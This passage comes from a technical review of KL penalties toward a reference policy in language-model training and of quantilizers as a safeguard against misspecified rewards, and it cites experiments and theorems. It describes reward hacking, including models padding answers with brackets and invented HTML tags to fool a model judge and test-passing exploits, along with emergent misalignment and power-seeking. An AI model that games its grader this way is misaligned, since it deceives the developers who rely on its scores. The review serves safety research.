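−ln σ( β · [average log probability of y_w − average log probability of y_l] − γ ),

where γ is a margin that the better answer should exceed. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 21.5 against 15.1 for DPO on a Mistral model, and 44.7 against 40.3 on an instruction-tuned Llama 3. It also cut training time by about 20%, since there is no second model to run.

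SimPO's average and margin partly replace the reference in DPO. Subtracting the reference's log probability partly corrects for length, because a long answer is improbable under both models. When Meng and colleagues dropped the reference but used total log probability instead of the average, the Mistral model's score fell to 11.9, below DPO's, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Liu, Liu and Cohan also tested a loss with total log probability and no reference. The resulting model scored 12.8, against 16.3 for DPO, and its answers were twice as long. These results are good evidence that simply deleting the reference from DPO does harm, but they don't test SimPO, which uses the average.

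The size of SimPO's advantage is uncertain. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared SimPO, DPO and several other methods after trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. No method did clearly better than DPO. Yuan and colleagues, who tried fewer settings, found SimPO ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for all four of their main models. DPO's own results vary widely between papers. With a Mistral 7B model and the same two public datasets, its length-adjusted score was 15.1 in Meng and colleagues' experiments, 16.3 in Liu, Liu and Cohan's, and 22.6 in Yuan and colleagues'. That 7.5-point range is wider than SimPO's largest gain over DPO on this measure in Meng and colleagues' experiments, which was 6.4 points.

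Gorbatovski and colleagues note that SimPO behaves much like DPO with a uniform reference, which gives every text the same probability. Xiao and colleagues' model produced unnatural text when they used such a reference in reinforcement learning, yet models trained with SimPO write normally. Meng and colleagues attribute this to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of the starting model, and found that the KL divergence from that model stayed fairly small. The starting model thus still limits the result, although it isn't in the loss. Meng and colleagues concede that without an explicit penalty, SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

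Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested how much of this stability comes from the fixed set of answers. They used the corresponding objective in reinforcement learning, where the model generates new answers throughout training. The model often exploited the reward model, at learning rates where training with a KL penalty stayed stable. They ran each setting only once, but the contrast suggests that SimPO depends on its dataset for some of the restraint that a reference would provide.

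Nearly all the evidence for and against the reference in DPO comes from benchmarks of ordinary helpfulness. These are a reasonable test of whether a model stays fluent without a reference, but they are poor at detecting rare harmful behaviour. A model that misbehaved in one answer out of 1,000 would have a 45% chance of answering all of AlpacaEval's roughly 800 instructions without misbehaving once.

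## Moving or dropping the reference in online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, no fixed set of answers limits how far a model moves from its starting point. Even so, many developers no longer penalize the model for moving away from a fixed reference. Some update the reference as the model trains, and others drop the penalty entirely.

### Resetting the reference

A reference reset replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy, so the measured divergence falls to zero and training continues. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) credits the technique to ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs on reasoning tasks. But *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's published training procedures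 also reset the reference periodically.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on tasks such as mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. It found that the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training proceeds, which shrinks the updates. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the team reset the reference policy and restarted the optimizer, clearing its running averages of past gradients.

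The second of the run's eight stages gives the cleanest evidence that resetting the reference helps. It kept the first stage's settings, and validation scores that had been falling improved again after the reset. Later resets came with other changes, such as a different reward or more samples per problem. Even in the second stage, the optimizer was restarted along with the reference, so their effects can't be separated. The penalty strength was only 0.0001, which means a nat of divergence lowered the objective by one ten-thousandth of the reward for a correct answer in mathematics, so restarting the optimizer may have mattered as much as the new reference.

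### Many resets and one weak penalty

If training reached the exact optimum after every reset, resetting would be the same as using a weaker penalty. The first round turns the reference into π₁(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), the closed-form optimum. The second round starts from π₁ and multiplies by the same factor again:

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(2r(y)/β).

After k rounds, the factor is exp(k·r(y)/β). A single run with penalty strength β/k and the original reference has exactly this optimum.

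The original reference therefore loses influence with every reset, although the penalty strength never changes. In the three-action example with β = 0.5 and the intended reference, the exploit's probability is 3.2% after one round, 32.1% after two and 99.6% after five. A developer who watches only the current penalty could miss this, because the divergence measured in the second round is 0.74 nats, while the policy is already 2.67 nats from the original model. Resets are suitable if the designer wants the reference for stability, but they undermine its purpose if the designer chose it to imitate trusted people.

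### Why resets can beat a weaker penalty

Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, and Ackermann and colleagues found that the two procedures then give different results. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using one reward model as the proxy. A larger reward model took the place of the true reward and also labelled the comparisons used to train the proxy. They reset the reference at regular intervals, spaced so that each round continued well after the reward had levelled off. In a second set of experiments, on AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The table shows how often each model's answers beat the dataset's own.

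| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 20.6% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 3B | 26.3% | 52.8% | 49.2% |

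For Pythia 1B on TL;DR, no weaker penalty with a fixed reference matched the resets, so the derivation above can't explain the gain, at least for this model. But resets made no real difference for the strongest model on TL;DR, and on AlpacaFarm they helped slightly at one size and hurt at the other two. The AlpacaFarm runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and used early stopping, which may have left the resets too little time to work.

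Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to training moving toward flatter maxima of the reward. A maximum is flat if small changes to the model's parameters barely lower the reward, and sharp if they lower it a lot. True quality probably changes gradually between similar answers, so a reward model that scores two nearly identical answers very differently is probably wrong about at least one of them. Sharp maxima are therefore more likely to be errors. In a Pythia 1B run, the gradient jumped after each reset and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward had settled, the gradient shrank, the maximum became flatter, and the reward model's error on the policy's own answers fell. The next round then began in a region where the reward model was more accurate.

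Ackermann and colleagues tested the idea more directly by dropping the KL penalty and penalizing the size of the gradient instead. On AlpacaFarm, the gradient penalty beat both kinds of reference at every model size, with a win rate of 59.2% for the 3B model. The result supports the link between flatness and accuracy, though it doesn't prove that resets work through flatness. Resets also take many more gradient steps. The formal argument assumes continuous actions, which language models don't have, and a reward model could be wrong across a broad, flat region. Adding resets to DPO changed win rates by less than two percentage points in either direction. They suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

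Huang, Jiang and colleagues offer a different account, in which resets help training find answers that the starting model already gives fairly often. With a fixed reference, training can come close to the maximum reward only if the penalty is weak. A weak penalty lets training move probability first to answers that are good but not the best, and the best answer can become so rare that training almost never samples it. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, yet basic policy-gradient training takes exponentially many steps to get within ε of the maximum reward, with or without a fixed KL penalty. With resets and a strong penalty in each round, the number of steps grows only about as fast as 1/ε³.

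The lower bound comes from a problem built to be difficult, and the guarantee for resets covers a simplified class of models. The guarantee also concerns the proxy reward used in training, whereas Ackermann and colleagues measured gains on a stand-in for the true reward. In the three-action example, the exploit scores highest on the proxy, so a method with this guarantee would find the exploit more reliably.

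### Training without a penalty

Other recipes have no KL penalty towards the starting model. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists GLM-5, Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3, and TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The GLM-5 team dropped the penalty to speed up improvement. Lambert and his co-authors on TMax found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set it to zero.

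Lambert gives two reasons for the trend. First, programs that check outputs are harder to exploit than learned reward models, so there is less need for a safeguard against reward errors. Second, in tasks with dozens of steps, the more urgent problem is a mismatch between the policy being updated and the slightly different one that generated the samples. Recent methods limit that mismatch directly, for example by ignoring tokens on which the two policies disagree too much.

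Whether Kimi's recipe has a reference policy depends on what counts as one. Lambert writes that it has none. Huang, Jiang and colleagues describe the method for K1.5 and K2 as fitting β ln(π/π_t) to each answer's reward minus the average reward, where π_t is the policy that generated the current batch. According to their analysis, this keeps the new policy close to π_t, much as a KL penalty with a frequently reset reference would. Neither description includes anything that keeps the policy close to the starting model throughout training.

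NVIDIA's researchers kept a small penalty for moving away from the reference because it stabilized training and stopped the model's answers from becoming too uniform. They argue that the case for dropping the penalty applies mostly to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. Their model could already write coherent reasoning, so it was worth keeping near its starting point.

Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show how much the choice depends on the reward. In one condition, a program checked the format and whether the final answer was correct. In the other, a small language model saw the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems, measured against the correct answers in both conditions.

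| Reward and model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact match, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With exact-match rewards, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. With a model as the judge, the larger model trained without the penalty ended far below its starting score. Models trained without the penalty learned to fill their answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge graded highly. A developer who drops the penalty because exact-match rewards are safe would need to restore it, or find a substitute, when switching to a model judge.

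Even with exact matching, training without a penalty carries some risk. On a harder set of problems, the 1.5B model trained this way first improved at every level of difficulty. Its accuracy then fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000 on the kinds of problem it had initially solved less than 20% of the time, while it kept improving slightly on the easiest ones.

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether a KL penalty lowers accuracy in mathematics. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with GRPO, reached an average accuracy of 48.7% without the penalty and 44.5% with it. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) reports results for the same model trained on nearly the same problems. Dropping the penalty raised the training reward, but test accuracy was 25.8% without the penalty and 26.6% with it, a difference well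 within the variation between runs. The benchmarks differ somewhat, and so does the amount of learning. Without the penalty, training raised accuracy over the starting model by 21 points in *Anchored Policy Optimization* and by only 3 in *SAGE*. Because the penalty discourages moving away from the starting model, it may have little effect on accuracy when training changes the model little.

### Rare correct solutions

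Some researchers object to a fixed reference because it preserves too much of the starting model's behavior. At the optimum, two equally correct solutions keep their original odds relative to each other, so a method that the starting model rarely uses stays rare. Researchers often measure this effect with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Training can raise single-answer accuracy (pass@1) while lowering pass@k for large k, because the model stops using methods that it once used occasionally.

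Wang and colleagues argue that the reference is useful mainly as a list of plausible continuations, and that its exact probabilities are a hindrance. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the beginnings of correct solutions to 1,000 problems. The correct next token was the model's most probable token 83.8% of the time and among its top eight 97.5% of the time. Their method therefore lets the policy concentrate on successful answers. When an answer scores below average, the update lowers the probability of each token in it and raises the total probability of the reference's other top-eight tokens at that position.

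On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method averaged 50.7% on pass@1 and 78.1% on pass@k, where k was 16 or 256 depending on the benchmark. Training without a penalty averaged 48.7% and 76.6%, and training with a KL penalty averaged 44.5% and 75.1%. Applying the KL penalty only to wrong answers gave 46.8% and 75.1%, so the timing of the penalty explains only part of the difference. The method didn't always prevent the loss of variety. For Llama 3.2 3B, pass@k fell from 55.1% before training to 47.1%, almost the same as with an ordinary KL penalty.

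Keeping only the reference's top choices makes the method insensitive to small errors in the reference's probabilities, but it also removes much of the protection those probabilities offered. A token among the top eight counts as plausible whether the reference gives it 30% or 0.1%. The pull towards the reference also acts only on answers with below-average scores, so it never acts on an exploit that passes the tests.

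Lee and colleagues keep the KL penalty but reshape the reference. They multiply its probability for each answer by a guide function q, which has the same effect on the optimum as adding β ln q to the reward. In their best version, q grows whenever the answer reaches a point where the model's next-token entropy is high. This favours answers that pass through such points, where the reasoning may branch. It doesn't directly favour unusual tokens, because q grows by the same factor whichever token comes next.

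This raised average pass@1 from 26.6% to 28.4% and pass@256 from 71.4% to 72.9%. A guide made of random noise reached 72.2% on pass@256, so much of that small gain may not depend on finding real branches. More specific evidence comes from a keyword search of the solutions, which found proof by contradiction in 3.3% of correct solutions to competition problems, compared with 0.8% after ordinary training.

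In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) study a more severe failure, where accuracy drops abruptly late in training. They group solutions whose probabilities rise and fall together during training into "strategies", and find that these roughly match recognizable solution methods. They argue that training concentrates on one strategy per problem until the model can no longer solve varied problems.

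They prove that no fixed KL penalty can always prevent this. If one strategy's reward exceeds the next best by enough, relative to β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on that strategy. For KL, this follows from the closed-form solution. With β = 0.01, an average reward that is 0.1 higher multiplies a strategy's odds against the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the reference. The theorem doesn't apply to strategies with exactly the same reward. Resetting the reference after a strategy has disappeared wouldn't help, because the new reference would lack it too.

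Their remedy uses the original model more narrowly. Another language model proposes four methods for each problem, and the model in training tries all of them. A penalty then compares how much the correct solutions under each method have gained in probability relative to the original model. It discourages unequal gains but not improvements that all the methods share. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3 4B scored 56.7% when trained this way, compared with 43.3% when trained with GRPO, with or without a KL penalty. GRPO with the same four prompts but without the new penalty also scored 43.3%, so the prompts alone don't explain the gain.

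*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a related penalty. It removes incorrect answers from both the reference and the current policy, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and measures the KL divergence from the reference to the policy. The penalty is zero whenever the policy keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers, even if it answers correctly much more often. If the checker also passes an exploit, the penalty therefore favours keeping the exploit's share of the passing answers too.

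### Keeping a safe model safe

A fixed reference has a clearer purpose when the starting model behaves well but the new training data may teach it to behave badly. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a KL penalty towards the original model prevents this. Most of the experiments use supervised fine-tuning, where the penalty plays the same role as in reinforcement learning.

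They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, with 5,400 examples each. They asked the model 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training data, and GPT-4o mini scored the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. They also checked for misaligned answers to new questions from the training domain.

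| Training data | Unrelated questions, no penalty | Unrelated questions, KL penalty | Same domain, no penalty | Same domain, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the misalignment on unrelated questions in every case, though the rate stayed above the original model's 0.08%. It also made incoherent answers much rarer. Kaczér and colleagues consider the drop within the training domain a drawback, because it shows that the penalty limits whatever the model learns from the data, though someone who doesn't want insecure code would welcome that drop.

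To test whether the penalty also blocks harmless learning, they built a set of algebra tasks in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. When the symbols kept their usual meanings, the penalized model reached 48% and the unpenalized one 37%.

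A task can be new to a model without causing this problem. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the original model scored zero by exact match. Fine-tuning raised the score to 41.6% without the penalty and 44.6% with it. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the penalty lowered final accuracy only from 90.7% to 87.7%. The penalty probably interferes more with learning a new meaning for the plus sign because the original model is confident about the old meaning, whereas the model has no such confident predictions in Faroese. Most of these figures come from single runs, but the Faroese result held up when the researchers repeated it.

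A designer can get similar protection without a reference policy. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% ordinary instruction data, choosing examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. This reduced misalignment on unrelated questions by 94% on average, and the model could still learn the swapped symbols. However, 11% to 15% of its answers were incoherent, compared with about 2% or less under the KL penalty. The KL penalty also protects the model only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little further training without it was enough for the misalignment to spread again.

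## Quantilizers and the base distribution

A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by reward, so no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base. Under a KL penalty, a high enough reward outweighs an action's low probability under the reference. A quantilizer uses rewards only to rank actions, so doubling the reward of an exploit that already ranks first would change nothing.

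### The bound on cost

Let D(a) be the probability that the base distribution gives to action a, and U(a) the action's expected utility, which in the three-action example is its proxy reward. A q-quantilizer goes down the list of actions from the highest U until it has collected a total probability of q under D. It then samples from the collected actions in proportion to D. An action above the cutoff gets probability D(a)/q, an action below it gets zero, and the action at the cutoff gets whatever remains, which is never more than D(a)/q. So for every action

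Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

The designer doesn't need to know c. The bound covers harms that nobody has thought of, as long as actions drawn from the base distribution rarely cause them.

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility of any policy that keeps expected cost within 1/q times that of the base distribution D for every non-negative cost function. To see why, consider a cost function that assigns 1 to a single action a and 0 to the rest. The bound then limits the probability of a to D(a)/q, and the same argument applies to every other action. Under these limits, expected utility is highest when the best action gets as much probability as its limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to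 one, which is how a quantilizer distributes probability. A designer who knows more about the cost, for instance that only edits to the test files are dangerous, can do better by forbidding those edits.

### Hidden costs and hidden benefits

The bound requires nonnegative costs, so an action may be worse than its utility suggests but never better. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens without this condition. He writes true performance as the proxy reward plus a hidden reward, and assumes the hidden reward averages at least −k under the base distribution. If the hidden reward is never positive, a q-quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q, and when q is well chosen, no other strategy has a better guarantee.

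In the three-action example with the intended reference, k is 0.1, because the exploit does 100 units of harm once in 1,000 tasks. The guarantee is 0.001 for plain imitation (q = 1) and 0.01 for q = 0.1. At q = 0.05 it drops to −0.98, although the expected proxy reward rises slightly, from 1.01 to 1.02. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this danger, in which adjusting one parameter seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. It also raises the question of how a designer would estimate the base distribution's expected error. Without that estimate, a designer can't tell that q = 0.1 is a good setting here and q = 0.05 is a bad one.

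If actions can also have hidden benefits of up to c, the guarantee falls by a further (1 − q)c/q, or 9 units for c = 1 and q = 0.1. Benefits in the demonstrations can offset large harms, so a tolerable average no longer means the harms are small. A quantilizer may then keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. For instance, the ordinary reply A might warn the user about the bug. The proxy doesn't measure this benefit, and a 0.1-quantilizer never chooses A. Carey proves that when hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. When harms have a limit but benefits don't, either imitation or outright maximization has the best guarantee.

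MIRI mentions Taylor's related finding that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The bound multiplies the base distribution's expected cost by 1/q, so it is of little use if that cost is already large.

### A wrong base distribution

The bound holds relative to the distribution the quantilizer actually samples from. If a learned distribution makes an action m times as likely as it is among the trusted people, the quantilizer can make it up to m/q times as likely as it is among them.

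| Base distribution | q | B (good) | C (exploit) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 1 |
| Misspecified | 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 10 |
| Intended | 0.01 | 90% | 10% | 10 |
| Misspecified | 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 100 |

The intended distribution has an expected harm of 0.1, so a designer who sets q to 0.1 expects a harm of at most 1. With the misspecified distribution, the harm is 10, ten times that limit. The second and third rows are identical because a tenfold error in the exploit's probability has the same effect here as making q ten times smaller. If the trusted people would never take some action but the imitation gives it any probability, no multiple of their expected harm limits the quantilizer's harm.

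### One step at a time or whole plans

The limit of 1/q applies to one draw. Suppose an agent makes five decisions in a row and quantilizes each separately with q = 0.1. Each action can become up to 10 times as likely given what came before, so a sequence of five can become up to 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely. If the agent instead ranks whole five-step plans and draws once from the top tenth, a plan can become at most 10 times as likely.

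Suppose harm occurs only if the agent makes an unusual choice at all five steps, and each of these choices independently has a one in ten chance under the base distribution. An agent that samples from the base distribution then causes harm in one run out of 100,000. If the unusual choice has the highest utility at every step, an agent that quantilizes each step causes harm every time, while an agent that quantilizes whole plans does so at most once in 10,000 runs.

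The stepwise factor is not a problem in the special case where each step's harm depends only on that step's action and earlier choices don't affect later situations. The total harm then stays within 10 times that of the base distribution. Most plans don't meet these conditions, because the effect of a later step usually depends on earlier ones.

Ranking whole plans also limits how much the agent can improve. A factor of 10 spread evenly over five steps is a factor of about 1.6 per step, equivalent to choosing from the top 63% each time. With the same total factor, the agent must stay closer to ordinary behaviour at each step of a longer plan.

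### Where a trusted distribution could come from

The obvious source for a quantilizer's base distribution is human behavior, since people rarely choose bizarre strategies. In practice, this means using a learned imitation of people, which will have errors. But a very accurate imitation is also a problem. If it predicts with near certainty what a person will do in a given situation, almost all the probability is on one action, and the quantilizer has little to select from. One could add variety by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which the person sees the options. This works only if those details really don't matter. Imitating a tired or distracted person also adds variety, but some of that variety comes from mistakes.

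A language model trained on human text is a more practical source of the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a LessWrong post, suggests asking such a model to describe how a good person would accomplish the task, then quantilizing over its answers. The model may instead portray someone who only thinks of themselves as good. Describing the person as extremely capable makes both better answers and dangerous ones more likely. The post's worst case is an answer in the style of a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist.

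A prompt of this kind is also a form of selection, which the factor 1/q doesn't include. If the model conditioned perfectly on a description that fits one author in 1,000, the prompt alone could make an answer 1,000 times as likely as it is in human text. Quantilizing afterwards with q = 0.1 raises the limit to 10,000 times. The designer has to trust the prompted distribution, and evidence about ordinary human writing is little help in judging it.

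A uniform distribution needs no data, but it depends on how the designer lists the actions, even when the available behaviour is the same. If the list for the programming task has three entries, the exploit has a probability of one third, and a 0.1-quantilizer always chooses it. If the list has 1,000 ordinary replies, 100 proper fixes and one exploit, the quantilizer chooses the exploit only 0.9% of the time. Listing many ways of tampering with the tests separately would make the probability of an exploit high again.

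Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that this kind of counting can favour dangerous outcomes. In their Pac-Man example, one move leads to death and another keeps the player alive to reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign three different utilities to these outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome requires staying alive. They prove a general version for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution: for most utility functions, the agent favours the larger set of outcomes. Since an agent that keeps its options open can reach more outcomes, they interpret this as a tendency to seek power. The theorem is about how many utility functions have this effect, not which one a designer will choose. It also doesn't cover a base distribution that gives power-seeking actions little weight, which is a good reason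 to prefer such a distribution to a uniform one.

### Random choice among corrupted rewards

A uniform base distribution can work well when good options greatly outnumber bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) studies an agent whose observed reward is wrong in a few states, for example because a shower short-circuits a robot's reward sensor. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ and stays there. Its base distribution is uniform over states, and the threshold replaces q.

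Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that at most m of S states are corrupt, and that at least (1 − δ)S states offer a reward of δ or more. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most m / [(1 − δ)S], and any other choice earns at least δ. The average true reward is therefore at least

δ · ( 1 − m / [(1 − δ)S] ),

which is highest when δ = 1 − √(m/S). If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose almost everything.

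The assumptions are demanding because the agent must be able to reach every state and stay there, and high rewards must be common. Everitt and colleagues ran their experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile appeared to give a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. One, two or four good tiles gave 0.9, and the rest gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs, with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, for comparison.

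| Good tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The quantilizer did better in every case, but results varied widely between runs, as one would expect if an agent settles on either a good tile or the corrupt one. With a single good tile, an agent that chose evenly between it and the corrupt tile would average 0.45. The agent with δ = 0.8 scored far lower, so it can't have chosen evenly.

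Choosing among whole policies is harder. If many policies lead to the same corrupt state, quantilizing with a uniform base distribution doesn't help, because most draws from the high-scoring policies will lead to that state. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that samples policies in proportion to the number of distinct states that supply their reward, but consider it unsuitable for practical use.

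### Experiments with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on recorded human play in three games. For each game, he ranked the episodes by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q.

| Game | Recorded episodes | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reaching the goal quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
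| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Time upright plus distance | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The paper describes using q values from 0.125 to 0.5, but it plots results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizer in all three games. Their performance relative to plain imitation was much worse than the theory might suggest. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper did substantially better than imitation, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

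Video Pinball was the only game where the guarantee applied, because trapping the ball can only lower the true reward. Yet even the proxy reward showed no clear trend there as q fell. Scarce data probably explains some of this. The top 1% of 380 episodes is about four episodes, compared with 38 in Hopper, and a network trained on so few may not play like any of them. The guarantee also assumes exact sampling from the base distribution, while Carey had only a finite set of recordings and a network that approximately imitated the best ones. His experiments are good evidence that imitating selected demonstrations is safer than maximizing a bad proxy, but weak evidence that it is better than imitating all of them.

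### Best-of-n sampling

With a language model, a designer can avoid this second round of imitation by sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. An answer can be returned only if it is drawn at least once, which happens with probability at most n times its probability under the reference. Best-of-n therefore satisfies the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

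Returning the best of n draws satisfies the cap less efficiently than the exact quantilizer, because all n draws may be mediocre. Drawing N answers and returning a random one of the top k gives a cap of N/k and comes closer to the exact quantilizer as N and k grow. The table compares three methods with a cap of 10, using the intended reference.

| Method | A (ordinary) | B (good) | C (exploit) |
|---|---|---|---|
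| Best of 10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% |
| Random choice from the top 10 of 100 | 11.9% | 87.1% | 1.0% |
| Exact 0.1-quantilizer | 0% | 99.0% | 1.0% |

The exploit is about equally likely in all three. With the misspecified reference, best-of-10 returns the exploit 9.6% of the time, so it protects against that error only slightly better than the exact quantilizer does.

Best-of-n also keeps the KL divergence from the reference small. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.40 nats for n = 10. The actual divergence in the example is 0.89 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows cases where the true divergence levels off as n grows while the bound keeps rising. The divergence levels off once the samples almost always include the best available answer, because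 further draws then rarely change the result.

Soft best-of-n draws n answers from the reference and returns one at random, with weights proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that as n grows, the output distribution approaches the optimum of the KL-regularized objective with penalty strength λ, and the divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n. As *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) illustrates, a very large λ gives the reference, and a λ near zero gives ordinary best-of-n. For any λ, no answer becomes more than n times as likely as under the reference, however high its reward.

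### Objections

Some critics regard a quantilizer as just a maximizer that can send only a short message. In a fixed list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution, a strategy from the top fraction q almost certainly appears within the first few multiples of 1/q entries. A maximizer can name its position in about log₂(1/q) bits, or 10 bits for q = 0.001. Conversely, if the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, the best short message is probable enough for a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q to find it. On this view, quantilizing adds nothing to the older idea of restricting an AI system's output.

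The argument compares the two agents' scores but not the harm they do. Suppose an agent must decide whether to press a dangerous button, a choice that needs only one bit. If pressing it has the higher utility, the maximizer always presses it. If trusted people press it once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 presses it at most twice in a million. The equivalence fails because a distribution modelled on people doesn't give high probability to every action that is easy to describe.

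*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a more practical objection, that a quantilizer gains only about log(1/q) bits of selection over the model it samples from, needs about 1/q samples to do so, and loses as much safety as it gains in power. The three-action example fits this, since quantilizing with q = 0.1 makes both the fix and the exploit ten times as likely. A commenter replies that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, not safer than the generative model itself. The commenter worries more about unsafe training data than about this trade-off, and suggests training a second model on the selected answers to avoid the repeated sampling. That model would again be an imitation, so the cap of 1/q would no longer strictly hold. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, still calls training a quantilizer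 an open problem.

A quantilizer might also hand its task to a maximizer. MIRI answers that this is unlikely if such delegation is very improbable under the base distribution. Whether it is depends on whose behaviour the distribution describes, because AI engineers build score-maximizing systems as part of their job. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it modifies itself or builds new agents.

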